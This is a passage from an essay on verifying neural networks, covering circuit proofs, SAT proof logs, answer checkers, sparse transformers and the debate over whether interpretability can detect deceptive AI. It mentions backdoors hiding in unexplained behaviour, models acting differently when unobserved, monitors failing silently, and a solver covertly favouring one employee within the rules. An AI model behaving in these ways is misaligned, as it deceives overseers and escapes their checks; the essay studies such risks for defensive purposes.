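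The final circuit has three connections, from the input through the first MLP and one program head to the answer. Somani proved that it gives the right quote mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the answer, and that each connection is necessary for some prompts. The whole computation took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt.

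Running the model would have been enough to check its answers on 1,280 prompts, as Somani acknowledges. The proof adds a guarantee about small disturbances inside the network. The answer depends on a weighted sum of the final activations, with weights uᵢ for the right quote mark and vᵢ for the wrong one. Changing every activation by at most δ can't reverse the answer if

margin > δ × sum of |uᵢ − vᵢ|.

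This held for δ = 0.01 on every prompt, and it covers infinitely many disturbances, which no amount of sampling could do.

The proof applies to the altered model and the listed prompts. It doesn't show that the original attention heads followed the program. Somani also reports a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof concerns an exact version of the weights, whereas computers round numbers as they run a network.

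*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes another method, by Hadad and colleagues, that proves a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous region of inputs. According to the paper, this method and the one by Gross and colleagues still work only on small models.

### Checking each answer

For some problems, we can check a network's answer without knowing how the network works. A solver that reports a formula as satisfiable can output the assignment, and a checker only has to find one true literal in every clause. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula, however long the solver searched.

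A solver can't support an "unsatisfiable" verdict by showing an assignment, so modern solvers can write a proof log instead, often in the DRAT format. Each line of the log adds a clause, or deletes one to save the checker time. To test an added clause, the checker sets all its literals to false and runs unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, the clause follows from those already present. DRAT also allows added clauses that may exclude some solutions but never make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The log ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

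The unsatisfiable formula from the third section needs only two lines:

(x ∨ y) (x ∨ ¬y) (¬x ∨ y) (¬x ∨ ¬y)

The first line adds the clause (x). If x is false, the first two clauses force y to be both true and false, so the checker accepts the added clause. The second line adds the empty clause. With x now true, the last two clauses give the same conflict, and the proof is complete.

A log from a neural network would work just as well. In the DPLL traces that Pan and colleagues trained transformers to write, each failed branch gives a clause that rules out its combination of guesses, and these clauses could form the log. The checker would reject an invalid step even if the final answer happened to be right. The main practical limit is length, because most complexity theorists expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof in any format.

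If the checker accepts only correct answers, and the system releases only what the checker accepts, then every released answer is correct. Komissarov points out that this holds for any search policy, even an adversarial one, so it doesn't matter that the Sudoku network mostly predicted the solution in one pass. In a test on 300 small Sudokus, the checker stopped all 35,200 grids that broke the rules. The solver produced most of these while working on the 11 puzzles it failed to solve.

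The guarantee holds only if the checker is correct and the network can't alter or bypass it. The clauses must also express what the user wants. If someone turns a hospital's staffing rules into a formula and forgets the limit on night shifts, a checked solution may still break that limit. The system may also give no answer.

A checker doesn't control which correct answer the network returns. If a formula has 2ᵏ solutions, the choice among them can carry k bits of information. A network that draws up timetables could favour one employee in every timetable without breaking a rule. Users can reduce this freedom by adding rules. They can also ask for the best solution under a stated measure, but then the system has to prove that no better solution exists.

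### When no checker exists

Most of what people ask of AI systems has no exact checker. No short program can confirm that legal advice is sound, or that a model would behave the same way if it thought nobody was watching. In these cases, knowing the model's internal procedure can help people find failures that ordinary tests miss.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a good example. They trained a small transformer on Python code and studied how it decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the preceding text, and uses a high average as a sign of a nested list (a list within a list). The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, including when they ran the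 whole model instead of the isolated circuit. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close two lists instead of one.

Random tests on short lists would probably not have revealed either problem. The explanation was useful because it predicted where the model would go wrong.

Internal signals may also reveal behaviour that a model rarely shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes models that researchers built with hidden harmful behaviour. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the activations. Those researchers knew that it was there, however. Finding unknown behaviour in an ordinary model is harder, and a failed search may just mean that researchers looked for the wrong signal.

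### What a match leaves open

Even a close match with a textbook algorithm would not establish how a network behaves on inputs outside the tested range. A network that performs unit propagation on formulas with 15 variables may do something else with 16. Barez and colleagues warn that tools based on internal signals can also stop working on new kinds of input without producing an error message, so a monitor may report no problems because it can no longer detect them.

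The unexplained share ε could contain harmless noise or the behaviour that matters most. A backdoor that responds to one input in 100,000 would fit within the parser's bound of 0.0000374. Most explanations leave far more unexplained. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it describes. They recommend that researchers report how much of a network they examined and claim only that they found no deceptive circuit in that part.

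A network may also contain other computation. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately ignored anything that didn't affect the 2-SAT answer, which makes sense for a network with a single output. In a language model, a part that plays no role in one task may be essential to another, or may do the same task in a different way. When Somani removed two heads selected for the quote task, before installing any programs, the model still chose the right quote mark on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts because it had another way to get the answer.

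Any later training changes the weights, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. Ordinary tests might not reveal the difference. Somani installed symbolic programs in a transformer with only about 8,000 parameters, then trained the whole network to restore its performance. The network recovered by routing around the programs, which no longer affected the result. For the larger model, Somani froze all the other weights and recorded a digital fingerprint of them, so that anyone can check that they haven't changed. An overseer could use a fingerprint in the same way to detect when a certificate no longer applies.

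Finally, a match doesn't show what a model's aims are. Unit propagation works the same way whether the clauses describe a hospital timetable or a plan to get past a security system, so a model could propagate constraints perfectly and use the result for any purpose. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about the circuits that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. Understanding these circuits helps people audit and change the model, but doesn't establish what the model should value or whether its behaviour reflects what people intend.

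### Can reverse engineering support safety decisions?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made an ambitious case for this research. He argues that developers can currently discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. This could also allow new uses in finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes may do serious harm and nobody can yet set firm limits on a model's behaviour.

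Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doesn't think current research, on model internals or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies model internals, and considers the work worth continuing as one layer of defence among several. In a later interview, Nanda no longer expected this work to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and didn't expect any other method to either.

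By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued for measurable tasks tied to specific safety goals, and cited work at Anthropic in which a simple change to a model's activations worked better than complex methods. Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously.

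A reply to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out that a developer may need to persuade other people that a model is deceptive, and suggests that internal evidence alone is unlikely to convince them. A regulator or a court may find a recorded harmful action much easier to assess than a disputed interpretation of activations.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues comes closer to Nanda's position. It says analysis of model internals will probably remain indispensable in the near term, but only alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards. It also cites an experiment in which automated auditors gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations.

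The results on constraint solving fit this more modest view. They show that researchers can make exact claims about a network's internals, and sometimes prove them, when the task has a formal definition. Deception has no formal definition, so researchers have no equivalent claim to prove. A passed check could reasonably support a narrow decision, such as using a particular network on formulas up to a tested size or choosing which inputs to test next, but it would be a poor reason to remove an answer checker that already works.

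### Would sparse training make larger models checkable?

Gao is optimistic partly because of OpenAI's sparse models. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

They compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted text equally well. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activations. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. One circuit, for closing a quotation, had just nine connections. Its main components had only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could inspect them all by hand. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance,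 which makes it unlikely that the model mainly used another route to do the tasks.

Small circuits are also easier to test formally. Somani took quote and bracket circuits from this work, fitted a small network to each one's behaviour, and used a solver to compare that network with a proposed program. Both programs matched every example in the dataset. The solver confirmed the bracket program for every input in a bounded range, but found a three-symbol input on which the quote program was wrong. These results apply to the fitted networks and only indirectly to the original circuits.

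Scale is the main difficulty. A larger sparse model was more capable and easier to interpret when the number of nonzero weights was held fixed. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge a year later. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the most capable models. Even the simple circuits each took about a day of a researcher's time.

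Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models, so that either model could take over part of the other's computation. The results are preliminary. A proof about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if someone also proved a limit on how far their computations differ.
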